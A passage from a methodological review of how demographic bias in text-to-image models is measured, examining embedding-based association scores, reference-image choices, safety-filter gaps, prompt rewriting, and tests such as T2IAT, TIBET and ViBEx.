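Some reference sets contain many different-looking people, and others contain nearly the same picture 50 times. Ghosh and Caliskan report variances of 0.1 to 0.12 for people from the USA, the UK, Australia, Germany, New Zealand and Canada, and below 0.01 for people from Papua New Guinea, Egypt, Bangladesh and Ethiopia. They conclude that the model depicts less privileged groups more uniformly.

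These figures don't directly measure how varied the people look. Ghosh and Caliskan say they compared the images for each prompt with each other, and they report the variance but give no formula. Presumably they calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of images (1,225 pairs in a set of 50) and then took the variance of those similarities. If so, a variance of 0.1 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.32, which is very wide for numbers that mostly lie between 0 and 1, while a variance below 0.01 means a standard deviation below 0.1.

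A low variance means only that the pairs are about equally similar. The variance would be zero if every pair had a similarity of 0.9, with the images near copies of each other, or if every pair had a similarity of 0.3, with no two images looking alike. The average similarity within each set would distinguish the two cases.

In the same study, images of "a person from Papua New Guinea" had an average similarity of 0.31 to images of "a man from Papua New Guinea" and 0.31 to images of "a woman from Papua New Guinea", both the lowest values for any country. If the model had one fixed picture of people from Papua New Guinea, those sets should have matched closely. Ghosh and colleagues did find very high similarities for the country, but they used a later version of the model and different prompts.

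Better evidence for unequal variety comes from Malakouti and colleagues, who counted what the pictures contained. Their study covers activities such as greetings, meals and weddings in 16 countries. For each activity, large language models wrote a list of visual elements one might expect, including objects, clothing and the arrangement of people. Another model described each generated image, and software matched the descriptions to the list. If the list has K elements, and q(d) is element d's share of all the matches in a set of ten images, the measure is

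diversity = −(1 / log K) × Σ q(d) log q(d)

The score equals 1 if every element appears equally often and 0 if only one ever appears. Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 0.68 for the five Global North countries and 0.62 for the other 11. FLUX.1 scored 0.66 and 0.60, and Qwen-Image 0.68 and 0.63. The differences are modest but consistent across the three models, and every country had the same seeds. The lists of elements could be less complete for some countries, although annotators from the countries concerned marked 90% of the elements they checked as correct.

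Differences in variety between reference sets affect the association score, so an evaluator should report the average similarity between images within each set before comparing anything with it.

Very low variety can also mean that the model hasn't learned the anchor's name. Image models always return an image, even for words they haven't learned. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026) show that Midjourney, a commercial system, produced nearly the same picture for unrelated prompts with unfamiliar words. For example, "Pagpag", a Tagalog word for a dish made from scavenged leftovers, could produce a painting of a woman with a cloud over her face.

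A wrong picture that strange would be easy to spot. But an evaluator who uses the name of a small ethnic group as an anchor might get 50 plausible portraits that have nothing to do with the group, particularly if the prompt also says "a photo of a person". A quick test is to put a made-up name in the same prompt. If the images for the two names are about as similar as two batches for the real name, the real name probably had no effect on the images.

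### Images that never arrive

Stable Diffusion has a safety filter that replaces images it classifies as sexual with a black square. Ghosh and Caliskan noticed this when they generated images of women from Colombia, Venezuela, Mexico, Egypt and similar countries. The filter replaced about 7 to 10 of the 50 images for each country. Elsewhere they report 17 missing images out of 150 for Colombia, Venezuela and Peru, an average of fewer than six per 50, so the exact rate is uncertain.

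The filter removed the most sexualized images, so the reference set for "woman from Colombia" is less sexualized than the model's full output. Generating extra images until there are 50 doesn't correct this, because the replacements have to pass the same filter.

Leaving the black squares in is worse. Suppose the 42 real pictures in a set have an average similarity of 0.60 to the test images and the eight black squares have 0.20. The average for the whole set is

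(42 × 0.60 + 8 × 0.20) / 50 = 0.536

The squares lowered the score by 0.064, more than the gap between "man" and "woman" in the same study. With an openly available model, the evaluator can turn the filter off. Otherwise, the best option is to exclude the squares and report how many there were for each anchor.

Commercial systems may refuse a prompt. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) sent 8,960 prompts to each of three systems and retried every refusal. Google's Imagen 4 eventually produced an image for every prompt. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 never produced one for 72% of the political prompts about China or 50% of those about Russia, compared with under 17% for English-speaking countries. The prompts about China and Russia were in Chinese and Russian, so the language may have contributed. Whatever the reason, a probe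 of "politician" with China as an anchor could use only images from the prompts the system allowed.

### Prompts that the system rewrites

Many commercial systems also pass the user's prompt through a language model that rewrites it, and the image model receives only the new version. This is harder to notice than a refusal, and users usually can't turn it off. Some companies return the rewritten prompt to programmers who use the system through code, but don't show it to ordinary users on the website. xAI stopped returning it in about March 2026.

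Prompt rewriting can change a prompt drastically. When Urman and colleagues asked DALL-E 3 for an image of an opposition politician in Australia, the rewritten prompt added the Sydney Opera House and a koala. For a person doing sports in Egypt, it added pyramids in the background. The rewriting also affects unmarked prompts. "A family" became a picnic with an East Asian mother, a Caucasian father and three children, each of a different ethnicity. An evaluator who saw only that picture might conclude that the image model tends to depict families as diverse, when the rewritten prompt had specified each person's ethnicity.

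To measure the effect, Urman and colleagues wrote 280 descriptions of everyday subjects, such as "a living room". They submitted each one in English without a country, and again for 31 combinations of language and place, with the place named and the text translated. The systems were DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5, with images collected between January 2025 and April 2026. Their first score compares the two rewritten texts:

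markedness = 1 − cos(rewritten prompt without a place, rewritten prompt with a place)

The embeddings here come from a text encoder. The scores matter for comparing places. A score above zero isn't a fault, because a system should write something different for a living room in Italy. The USA had the lowest scores in all three systems, from 0.21 to 0.31, and the UK came next with 0.24 to 0.35. Finnish prompts about Finland reached 0.47, but part of that score may come from translation, since the comparison text was always in English.

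A second score measures *flattening*, the repetition of a small set of distinctive words whatever the subject. Switzerland and the Nordic countries scored highest, with at least one of their ten most distinctive words appearing in 77% to 96% of the rewritten prompts. The prompts for Finland included snow and birches even when the subject was advertising or politics, and those for Switzerland included chalets. Flattening therefore doesn't follow the usual division between rich and poor countries, and an evaluator can't assume that European anchors are free of it.

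An image model might add a chalet by itself, so similar words in the prompts and the pictures don't prove that the rewriting causes the stereotypes. To test this, Urman and colleagues gave the original and rewritten prompts for the USA, the UK, Australia and India to two image models that do no rewriting, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2. Another model then described the images. With the rewritten prompts, the average flattening score of these descriptions rose from 0.75 to 0.86 for SDXL Lightning and from 0.85 to 0.98 for FLUX.2.

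Words such as "kangaroo" and "outback" for Australia, and "pub" and "cobblestone" for the UK, were distinctive only in the images from rewritten prompts. India was a partial exception because both image models drew bindis and dhotis even from the original prompts, though the rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

This is strong evidence that rewriting can cause stereotyped images, though the rewritten prompts came from a single system and the main experiment covered only four countries. A smaller follow-up on Switzerland, which separated the effect of translation from that of rewriting, supported the same conclusion.

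Rewriting undoes the matching of prompts in an anchor probe. "A person from Germany" and "a person from Nigeria" differ by one word when the evaluator types them, but the image model may receive two paragraphs that describe different clothes, weather and buildings. If a test concept then comes out closer to Germany, the evaluator can't tell from the final images whether the association came from the image model or the language model. The result could also change if the company replaced only the language model.

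When the rewritten prompts are available, the evaluator should save them and check whether the words added to the anchor and test prompts overlap. Running the original and rewritten versions through an open model, as Urman and colleagues did, gives a rough idea of how much the rewriting contributes. Eschner and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing Stable Diffusion 3, which doesn't rewrite prompts. If the company reveals nothing, the evaluator can still use a probe to describe the system as a whole, but can't attribute the result to the image model. Users encounter the whole system, and Urman and colleagues argue that audits should cover it.

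### Photographs as references

Photographs avoid the filter, the rewriting and the model's own caricatures, but they change what the probe measures. It now measures which real people or places in the collection a test concept resembles, rather than which of the model's pictures of groups it resembles.

When Eschner and colleagues used images that Stable Diffusion 3 generated for "Latino" and "Caucasian" as references, the concept "male" leaned strongly toward "Caucasian". When they used FairFace photographs instead, with equal numbers of men and women in each group, only a slight lean remained, which they suspect comes from CLIP. The generated sets were probably unbalanced by gender, so "male" matched the set with more men. An evaluator studying the model would want to know about that imbalance, but one who wanted the anchors to differ only in ethnicity would have to remove it.

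The right collection depends on what the anchor represents. FairFace's varied everyday photographs of faces suit anchors for gender, age or ethnicity. The Chicago Face Database has studio portraits with matching clothes and plain backgrounds, so scenery can't influence the score, but few generated images look like studio portraits. GeoDE contains photographs of everyday objects from several regions of the world, and Dollar Street shows homes and household goods from families with different incomes. Those two would suit a test concept such as "a kitchen" much better than "a doctor".

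Search engines offer a wider choice of subjects and less control. Malakouti and colleagues collected 20 photographs for each activity and country from Google, ten with an English search and ten with a translated one, and kept the five that best matched the prompt according to CLIP. They used them as a baseline for exaggeration. For each of a list of stereotyped elements d, they measured how well it matched a generated image Iₙ and subtracted its average match with the photographs:

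exaggeration = average over the images Iₙ of [the largest value, over all d, of max(0, match(Iₙ, d) − average match of the photographs with d)]

All six image models exaggerated more for the Global South than for the Global North, by between 0.01 for GPT-Image-1 (0.07 against 0.06) and 0.04 for Qwen-Image (0.10 against 0.06). These gaps are small, and in several models the spread of the scores is about as large. The choice of photographs may have shrunk the gaps. Malakouti and colleagues used a score like CLIP's to pick the five photographs, even though they found that such scores tend to be higher for exaggerated images. If that score favored the most stereotyped photographs, the baseline was too high and the generated images look less exaggerated than they are.

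Generated images also often have smoother skin, softer light and tidier compositions than photographs, whichever group they show, and an encoder can pick this up. If both anchors consist of photographs from the same source, the difference lowers both similarities by about the same amount and mostly cancels out of the association score. It doesn't cancel if one group's photographs are more polished. If the German photographs come from good cameras and the Nigerian ones from cheap phones, for example, glossy generated images will score closer to the German anchor whatever they show. Using photographs for one anchor and generated images for the other would be worse, since nearly every generated test image would score closer to the generated anchor.

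Evaluators should run the probe with both generated images and photographs as references when possible. If a test concept leans toward "Nigeria" with generated references but away from it with photographs, its images probably resemble the model's clichés about Nigeria more than the country itself. Comparing the generated Nigerian images with the photographs by eye should show what those clichés are.

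## Scoring generated images against reference images

Once the encoder has turned the test and reference images into embeddings, the evaluator can compute a score from them. There are several ways to do this, and they can give different results for which anchor is closer.

### Averages and differences

The simplest score compares every test image with every reference image and averages the cosines. For a set T of n test images and a set A of m reference images, it is

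M(T, A) = (1 / nm) × Σ cos(t, a), summed over every t in T and every a in A

Ghosh and Caliskan's 0.64 for "person" and "man" is a score of this kind. Such a number is hard to interpret alone, because a shared backdrop raises it too. Evaluators therefore usually subtract, so that whatever all the pictures share mostly cancels. For one test image t and two anchors A and B,

s(t, A, B) = [mean of cos(t, a) over all a in A] − [mean of cos(t, b) over all b in B]

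This is the formula of the Word Embedding Association Test with images in place of words. The association score is the average of s over all the test images, which equals M(T, A) − M(T, B).

The 50 individual values of s are also worth keeping, because very different sets of images can have the same average. Suppose two test concepts both have an association score of 0.02 toward "man". For the first, every image scores exactly 0.02. For the second, 30 images score +0.10 and 20 score −0.10. The second concept probably produced 30 men and 20 women. The first might have produced 50 similar people, or images with no people but a color scheme slightly more common in the pictures of men.

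### Why uniform sets score higher

The mean pairwise cosine also depends on how varied each set is. To see why, scale every embedding to length 1, which doesn't change any cosine. The cosine of two such vectors is simply their dot product, and the average of all the dot products between two sets equals the dot product of the two averages:

M(T, A) = (1 / nm) × Σ t · a = [(1/n) × Σ t] · [(1/m) × Σ a] = t̄ · ā

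Here t̄ is the average of the test embeddings and ā is the average of the anchor's embeddings. A dot product is the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so

M(T, A) = ‖t̄‖ × ‖ā‖ × cos(t̄, ā)

Only the last factor describes whether the two sets point the same way. The other two describe how uniform each set is. An average of identical unit vectors has length 1, but vectors that point in different directions partly cancel, and their average is shorter. If r is the average similarity between different images in a set of m, then

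‖ā‖² = 1/m + (1 − 1/m) × r

For 50 images, an average similarity of 0.90 gives a length of 0.95, and an average similarity of 0.63 gives a length of 0.80. Suppose these are the reference sets for two anchors, and the test concept points equally close to both:

| | Uniform anchor | Varied anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the test set's average | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Length of the anchor's average | 0.95 | 0.80 |
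| Cosine between the two averages | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mean pairwise cosine (product of the three) | 0.77 | 0.65 |

The association score favors the uniform anchor by 0.12, although the test concept's direction is no closer to one anchor than the other. That is more than twice the gap between "man" and "woman" in Ghosh and Caliskan's study. The varied anchor would score lower even if it pointed in exactly the same direction as the test concept, because its score would then be 0.90 × 0.80 × 1 = 0.72.

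The remedy is to divide the anchor's average by its own length before comparing:

c(t, A) = t · (ā / ‖ā‖)

Dividing each anchor's average embedding by its length removes the gap, since both anchors then score 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 on average over the test images. Dividing the test set's average by its length too gives 0.90 for both. This second division matters when comparing several test concepts, because a varied set of test images shrinks all of its association scores toward zero. If the "doctor" images are more varied than the "nurse" images, "doctor" can look less gendered for that reason alone. Holtermann and colleagues' language score already includes the division for the anchor because it takes the cosine between an image and an average embedding.

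The unnormalized score is a valid estimate of how similar a randomly chosen test picture is to a randomly chosen anchor picture, and a varied anchor does offer fewer close matches. But someone who reports that a model associates doctors with men usually means that the pictures lean toward men, not that the model draws men more uniformly. The normalized score is the better choice for that claim.

Normalizing has its own drawbacks. If half of the German pictures are portraits and half are landscapes, their average may resemble neither. Small sets are also a problem. Suppose two anchors have the same true direction, with average similarities of 0.90 and 0.63 within their sets, as above. With five images per set, the average of the more varied set will usually be further from the true direction, so that anchor's normalized score will be about 0.04 too low relative to the other. With 50 images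 per set, this error is only about 0.004.

Sets of generated images are often very uniform. In *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, all 20 images had the same value for an attribute in 26.6% of the combinations of object, model and demographic group. Laptops "for women", for example, came out rose gold. The researchers also measured how concentrated the attributes were, on a scale where 1 means a single value always appears. The average was 0.34 for Google's Imagen 4 and 0.63 for Qwen-Image, so uniformity may affect one model's scores much more than another's.

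An evaluator can check published scores for this effect only if the study reports the average similarity within each set. Ghosh and Caliskan's gap of 0.05 between men and women could come from a difference in variety alone if the images of men had an average similarity of 0.75 to one another and the images of women 0.63. They report only variances, so readers can't rule this out. In a before-and-after comparison like the one in *I-CARE*, a score based on mean cosines could also change just because unlearning made some images more uniform.

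### Counting the nearest anchor

The last score converts similarities into a percentage:

share(A) = (number of test images more similar to A than to any other anchor) / n

The share of images that lean toward "man" doesn't reflect how strongly each image leans. The two earlier concepts both scored 0.02, but the one with 50 images leaning weakly toward "man" gets a share of 100%, and the one with 30 leaning strongly gets 60%. An evaluator who saw only the shares would conclude that the first concept was far more male.

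Shares can also magnify the effect of uniformity. In the example with the two anchors, a test image with a cosine of 0.90 to both directions has an average similarity of 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 to the uniform anchor's images and 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 to the varied anchor's images. Nearly every test image would count toward the uniform anchor, so the evaluator might report a share close to 100% for a concept that leans toward neither anchor. Comparing each image with the normalized averages prevents this.

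In *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how labeling every image affects the measurement of gender. They generated 6,000 images of "one real person" with three open models, and two people labeled every image by hand. The annotators couldn't determine a gender in 12.48% of the images, because the picture showed nobody, several people or someone's back. CLIP's labels matched the annotators' on 95% of the clear images, but it also labeled all the unclear ones male or female. CLIP compared each image with written labels, but forcing a choice between sets of reference images has the same consequence.

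Discarding images that CLIP classified with low confidence made the bias estimates less accurate. A version that required 90% confidence removed 98% of the unclear images but also 81% of the clear ones, and it overestimated the gender imbalance of one model by 27%. This is probably partly because only three or four of the 20 images per prompt were left, and a sample that small is often lopsided by chance.

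Lyu and colleagues got much better results by using other software to remove pictures with no visible face or more than one prominent person. They then cropped each remaining picture to the person and labeled it with CLIP. Their estimates were within 1.3% of the hand-labeled imbalance for all three models. Evaluators who report shares for a gender probe should do something similar and state how many images they left out.

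### The Text-to-Image Association Test

The Text-to-Image Association Test, or T2IAT (Wang and colleagues, 2023), combines the difference formula with a significance test. The evaluator starts with a neutral prompt such as "a photo of a child studying astronomy", makes two more versions by replacing "child" with masculine words in one and feminine words in the other, and generates images for all three. The anchors are pictures of boys and girls studying astronomy rather than boys and girls in general, so telescopes and night skies should appear in both reference sets and cancel out in the subtraction.

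The test compares two concepts at a time, for instance science and arts, each with its own marked images. With X for the unmarked science images, Y for the unmarked arts images, and subscripts A and B for the male and female versions, the differential association is

S = [mean of s(x, X_A, X_B) over all x in X] − [mean of s(y, Y_A, Y_B) over all y in Y]

A positive S means that science leans further toward "male" than arts does. Both might lean male, or both female.

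To test whether S could be due to chance, Wang and colleagues shuffled the prompts between the two concepts 1,000 times, as in the Word Embedding Association Test, keeping the two groups equal in size. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose S is larger in absolute value than the observed S. The effect size, d, is S divided by the pooled standard deviation of the individual image scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

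The researchers ran eight tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1, with 10 images per prompt and CLIP as the encoder. Most prompts used word lists from psychology, such as 25 flowers and 25 insects. In the six tests with "pleasant" and "unpleasant" as anchors, the researchers added words such as "sunrise" or "poison" to the unmarked prompt. The table lists the tests from largest to smallest effect, ignoring sign.

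| Concepts compared | Anchors | d | S | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.492 | 0.033 | < 0.001 |
| Light skin / dark skin | pleasant / unpleasant | −1.237 | −0.025 | 0.019 |
| Straight / gay | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.113 | 0.033 | 0.003 |
| Careers / family | male / female | 0.639 | 0.026 | < 0.001 |
| Musical instruments / weapons | pleasant / unpleasant | 0.528 | 0.015 | 0.118 |
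| European American / African American names | pleasant / unpleasant | 0.323 | 0.011 | 0.270 |
| Science / arts | male / female | 0.193 | 0.019 | 0.200 |
| Judaism / Christianity | pleasant / unpleasant | −0.099 | −0.003 | 0.442 |

Four results are significant at the 0.05 level. Three match associations that people are known to hold: flowers with pleasantness, straight people with pleasantness, and careers with men. The fourth is a large effect that reverses the usual stereotype, with dark skin closer to "pleasant" than light skin is.

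The reversal may come from how the test builds its anchors. The "pleasant" images for dark skin are pictures of dark-skinned people, generated from prompts with a pleasant word added. An image generated without an added word will be most similar to whichever reference images the added words changed least. If adding "poison" transforms a portrait and adding "honest" barely changes it, the original portrait scores as pleasant. This effect cancels out when the words change the images for both concepts equally. But if the unpleasant words changed the pictures of dark-skinned people more than those of light-skinned people, S would be negative whether or not any picture looked pleasant. Differences in variety among the four reference sets could have a similar effect. Nobody has tested either explanation for this result, so the result is weak evidence about the model's skin-color bias in either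 direction.

The results that were not significant also need careful interpretation. The religion test used only four words for each faith, such as "synagogue" and "torah". Eight prompts can be split into two equal groups in only 35 ways, so only the split with the largest difference between groups could reach the 0.05 threshold. Wang and colleagues write that this test "overturns" a stereotype known from psychology, but that claim is far too strong because the test could hardly have detected the stereotype. They also describe musical instruments as much more strongly associated with pleasantness than weapons are, although the p-value was 0.118.

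Effect sizes are hard to compare between tests. The difference in raw similarity is larger for science and arts (0.019) than for instruments and weapons (0.015), but the effect size is less than half as large. Since d is S divided by the standard deviation of the image scores, the values in the table imply standard deviations of about 0.10 for science and arts, 0.04 for careers and family, and 0.03 for instruments and weapons. The small d for science and arts therefore reflects the wide spread of the scores more than a small difference.

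Wang and colleagues also used the simpler score s on occupations, with 100 images for each of the unmarked, masculine and feminine prompts. Computer programmers and pharmacists leaned male, while elementary school teachers, librarians, announcers and chemists leaned female. The researchers then calculated the same score from CLIP's embeddings of the prompts. For computer programmers, it was −0.0039 for the text and 0.0186 for the images, and they interpret such changes as the image generator amplifying stereotypes. The change of sign is interesting, but the sizes aren't comparable, because sentences and pictures may differ in how widely their cosines are spread. A difference of 0.02 could be big for one and small for the other.

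### What the students saw

Wang and colleagues recruited university students to check the scores against human judgment. For each set of concepts, three students looked at 20 images from unmarked prompts and chose the anchor that seemed more closely associated with the images.

| Concept | Images judged closer to "pleasant" | Concept | Images judged closer to "male" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 100% | Science | 75% |
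| Insects | 15% | Arts | 30% |
| Musical instruments | 90% | Careers | 75% |
| Weapons | 5% | Family | 40% |

The agreement between the students and the scores, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.55. This measure compares two rankings pair by pair and equals 1 if every pair is in the same order, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Over eight concepts, a tau of 0.55 would mean that about 21 of 27 pairs were in the same order, leaving out the tie between science and careers. That is moderate agreement, but two unrelated rankings of eight items would agree at least this well by chance more than one time in 20. The evidence therefore doesn't establish the study's conclusion that the scores "can properly represent human's perceptions".

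The test and the students disagree most clearly on science and arts. The students judged 75% of the science images and 30% of the arts images to be more male, a gap of 45 percentage points. For careers and family the gap was 35 points. Yet the test's result was highly significant for careers and family and insignificant for science and arts. With 20 images per concept, the students' gap for science and arts is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the p-value that the model has no bias regarding science and arts.

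The students were probably looking at the person in the picture, while the encoder compared everything in it. The images for "astronomy", "chemistry" and "geology" have little in common apart from the person, which would explain why the scores for science and arts varied so widely. An insignificant association score is therefore poor evidence that a model draws men and women equally often. In a case like this, counting the men and women in the images would have been better.

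### Comparing matched pictures one by one

An evaluator can remove much of this noise by comparing each unmarked picture only with its own counterparts. Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023) built about 73,000 triplets of prompts that differ only in gender for *Stable Diffusion Exposed*. One triplet consists of "a person at a table with a dog in a kitchen" and two versions that replace "person" with "man" or "woman". Most of the triplets came from four collections of image captions, and ChatGPT wrote another 811 about professions. The three pictures generated from each triplet started from the same random seed, so they often have the same composition.

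For N triplets, with pᵢ for the unmarked version and wᵢ for the feminine version of triplet i, the score is

similarity = (1/N) × Σ cos(pᵢ, wᵢ)

and likewise for the masculine version. The sum has N terms, not N², because it never compares a picture of a kitchen with a picture of a beach. Variety among the scenes therefore doesn't lower the score.

Wu and colleagues calculated this similarity at three stages: the embedding of the prompt, the model's internal representation of the image after it has removed the noise, and the finished picture. They compared the finished pictures using six measures, including CLIP and DINO, an encoder that learns from images without captions. The table shows how much closer the unmarked version was to the masculine version than to the feminine one in Stable Diffusion 2.0. Negative numbers mean that it was closer to the feminine version.

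| Source of the prompts | Prompt | Denoised representation | Picture, CLIP | Picture, DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC | +0.002 | +0.023 | +0.020 | +0.036 |
| COCO | +0.001 | +0.012 | −0.002 | +0.014 |
| TextCaps | +0.001 | +0.022 | +0.020 | +0.034 |
| Flickr30k | +0.001 | +0.008 | −0.007 | +0.017 |
| Professions | 0.000 | +0.013 | +0.011 | +0.019 |

In most of the entries, the unmarked pictures are closer to the masculine version, and with DINO this is true for every source. The study's main text says the trend holds in all datasets and all models, but the detailed results in its supplement contradict this for CLIP. With CLIP, the unmarked pictures are slightly closer to the feminine ones for COCO and Flickr30k in all three versions of Stable Diffusion. Those two datasets supply 93% of the triplets. The pictures are the same for each encoder, so switching the encoder alone reversed the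 result.

Some Flickr30k prompts are also faulty because software swapped the gender words. For example, it turned "a small group of people hikes through a forest" into "a small men of people hikes through a forest". But these faults can't explain why two encoders disagree about the same pictures.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the bias starts in the text embedding, because the neutral prompts are already closer to the masculine ones, but the evidence for this is thin. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, the differences in similarity are 0.002 or less. For professions, the neutral prompt has a similarity of 0.85784 to the feminine prompt and 0.85783 to the masculine one, yet the images still lean masculine. A tiny difference in the text could conceivably have a large effect on the image, but it is just as possible that much of the bias comes from the image generator.

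To test the role of chance, the researchers took one caption about a person watching falling balloons and generated each version with 1,000 seeds. The average CLIP similarity to the unmarked picture was 0.864 for the masculine version and 0.844 for the feminine one. The DINO averages were 0.625 and 0.557. For that caption, at least, the lean toward the masculine version doesn't depend on the choice of seeds.

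### When the anchors don't show what the prompt requested

With matched prompts, the model may ignore the word that marks the anchor, and this problem is most serious when a stereotype is strong. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 1,831 triplets, each with an unmarked prompt, a stereotyped one and one that contradicts the stereotype. Qwen-Image drew a man in every image sampled for "a woman mover helping with relocation". In scenes where all three images from the unmarked prompt showed the stereotype, the model followed 97% of the stereotyped prompts but only 54% of the contrary ones. For the contrary prompts, 31% of the images showed the stereotype instead.

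Suppose the unmarked prompt for a job always produces men. Pictures of men doing the job have an average similarity of 0.80 to one another and 0.60 to pictures of women doing it, so a correct pair of anchors would give an association score of 0.20. If 31% of the supposed pictures of women show men, the similarity to the "woman" anchor rises to

0.69 × 0.60 + 0.31 × 0.80 = 0.66

and the association score falls to 0.14. For the movers it would be close to zero, because all three prompts produce men. The probe thus underestimates the lean precisely where the default is strongest. T2IAT and Wu and colleagues' method both have this problem. An evaluator should look through the marked images and report how many of them show what the prompt specified. Discarding the failures makes the anchors cleaner, but the failure rate is itself evidence of a strong default.

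Dai and colleagues also provide a recent check on the difference score. For each triplet, they used CLIP to measure whether the unmarked image was closer to the stereotyped image or to the contrary one from the same seed. The image leaned toward the stereotype in 67.7% of cases, by 0.046 on average. They had kept only triplets that at least one of two AI judges rated as leaning that way, so the percentage doesn't estimate how often Qwen-Image stereotypes. But CLIP wasn't used in the selection, and its average across all 4,705 candidate triplets was −0.003. The higher average in the selected triplets shows that the score did respond to the same tendency as the judges.

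Agreement on individual images was poor. CLIP's lean correlated at only 0.22 and 0.25 with the two judges' leans, while the judges correlated with each other at 0.45. CLIP was also much better at some subjects than others. Its lean was half a standard deviation for gender but less than a tenth for age, and it was slightly in the wrong direction for disability. The difference score can therefore detect a stereotype when averaged over many pictures, but it is a poor guide to whether any one picture is stereotyped.

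### Comparing contents instead of embeddings

An association score doesn't show what similar pictures have in common, but comparing lists of their contents can. Wu and colleagues used software to detect objects in their images. For every source and all three models, the objects in the unmarked pictures matched those in the masculine pictures better than those in the feminine ones. In the Flickr30k pictures, baseball teams appeared mostly with men, and salads and children mostly with women. Where DINO and CLIP disagree, these findings agree with DINO, which makes the masculine default more credible. But the software missed some things that people could see. In a check on 100 images, only 227 of the 346 nouns in the prompts were found by both the software and a human.

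Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues (2023), in *TIBET*, turned such lists into a general association score. A language model reads the unmarked prompt, suggests kinds of bias that might affect it and writes a set of anchor prompts for each. The image model generates 48 pictures per prompt. A second AI model then answers questions about every picture, such as "What is the person wearing?", and the software counts the words in the answers. The Concept Association Score compares the word counts for the unmarked prompt with those for an anchor:

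CAS = Σ min(wᵢ, vᵢ) / Σ max(wᵢ, vᵢ)

Here wᵢ and vᵢ are the frequencies of word i in the two sets. Suppose that for "a philosopher", "beard" appears in the answers for 80% of the pictures, "book" for 60% and "woman" for 10%. For "a female philosopher", the figures are 0%, 60% and 90%. The smaller frequencies for each word add up to 0.7 and the larger ones to 2.3, so the score is 0.7/2.3, or about 0.30. The evaluator can also see that the difference comes entirely from "beard" and "woman".

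To summarize a kind of bias with K anchors, *TIBET* measures how unequal the K scores are:

MAD = (1/K) × Σ |CASₖ − average CAS|

The researchers divide this by its largest possible value and take the square root, which inflates small differences. For example, the average scores in Stable Diffusion 1.5 across 11 occupations were 0.56 for the male anchor and 0.44 for the female one. The difference is 0.12, but putting those two averages into the formula gives 0.35. A value of zero is ambiguous, since it can mean that the test images resemble every anchor equally well or that they resemble none.

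Chinchure and colleagues tested whether their measure agrees with people's judgments of bias. Ten participants looked at 10 pictures for each prompt and rated the strength of biases such as gender and age. The correlation between their ratings and the measure was 0.51. When the researchers replaced the word counts with the mean pairwise cosine of CLIP embeddings, the correlation fell to 0.07. The word counts also identified the strongest bias correctly in 75% of cases, compared with 50% for the cosines.

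This is a warning against using mean cosines to rank different kinds of bias, but it applies less to the usual anchor probe, which compares two anchors of the same kind. The word counts also had an advantage because the AI model answered direct questions about what the participants rated (gender, age and ethnicity), while the cosine covered lighting, background and everything else. This focus is a limitation when nobody knows in advance what to ask. If pictures of women are brighter than pictures of men and no question concerns brightness, the word counts won't show the difference, but the embeddings may.

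The answers can also be wrong. Chinchure and colleagues estimate that the AI model answered incorrectly 18% of the time, and in simulations errors at that rate changed the association scores by only 4.7% and the summary measure by 13.1%. But the simulations assumed that errors occur independently in each picture, so many cancel out. A model that always identified people with long hair as women would repeat that mistake across pictures, and a larger sample wouldn't correct it.

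## Scoring images against written descriptions: forward and inverse queries

Comparing images only with other images requires a new batch of pictures for every test concept. CLIP also encodes text, so an evaluator can instead describe the concept in a sentence and compare that sentence with existing pictures. ViBEx, the tool Eschner and colleagues built, uses this method. Its scores are not probabilities, although they look like them. It returns each score in about a second and a half, so a user can try dozens of ideas in one sitting.

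### How a query works

A session starts with two anchors, such as "woman" and "man". The image model generates 50 pictures of each, which is slow but happens only once. The user then looks through the 100 pictures and adds test concepts based on the pictures or on a bias they already suspect.

The concepts form a tree with the word "picture" at its root. Each line in the tree is labeled with a connecting phrase, such as "that shows a" or "wearing a", so a path from the root outward forms a description. For example, adding a branch to "picture that shows a female person" can produce "picture that shows a female person wearing a suit". Users can combine the same few concepts in many ways without retyping them.

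Building these trees takes some practice. In a pilot study, nine people with a background in computer science created 121 concepts. Two participants misused the connecting phrases so often that Eschner and colleagues excluded their trees. Of the remaining descriptions, 78.7% were correct. ViBEx now displays the whole description when the user points at a concept, so mistakes are easier to notice.

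CLIP turns the description t and each image I into embeddings, and ViBEx rescales their cosine similarity so that it runs from 0 to 1 instead of from −1 to 1:

s(I, t) = (cos(I, t) + 1) / 2

The forward and inverse queries both use this similarity, but they apply it to different images and texts.

| | Forward query | Inverse query |
|---|---|---|
| Images | The 100 anchor images | Five new images of the test concept |
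| Text | The test concept | The two anchor concepts |
| Waiting time | One to two seconds | Up to a few minutes |
| Meaning of a lean toward "woman" | Pictures of women match the concept better than pictures of men do | Pictures of the concept match "woman" better than "man" |

A forward query returns a score even if none of the anchor images shows the concept. One expert who used ViBEx found that "doctor" leaned toward men and "nurse" toward women, although the anchor images contained no doctors or nurses. Here CLIP is comparing ordinary pictures of women and men with the word "nurse", so the score reflects CLIP's associations more than the image model's. Eschner and colleagues later ran inverse queries for both occupations, which showed that Stable Diffusion 3 does link them to gender.

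### The Bayes score

ViBEx colors each concept in the tree according to a score that it calculates from the forward query. The score uses Bayes' theorem, a rule for reversing a conditional probability. Here it should convert "how likely is gray hair in a picture of a woman?" into "how likely is a gray-haired person to be a woman?":

P(anchor | concept) = P(concept | anchor) × P(anchor) / P(concept)

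ViBEx fills in the right-hand side as follows:

- P(anchor), the *prior*, is 1/2 for each of two anchors, because both have the same number of images.
- P(concept | anchor), the *likelihood*, is the average similarity between the concept and that anchor's 50 images.
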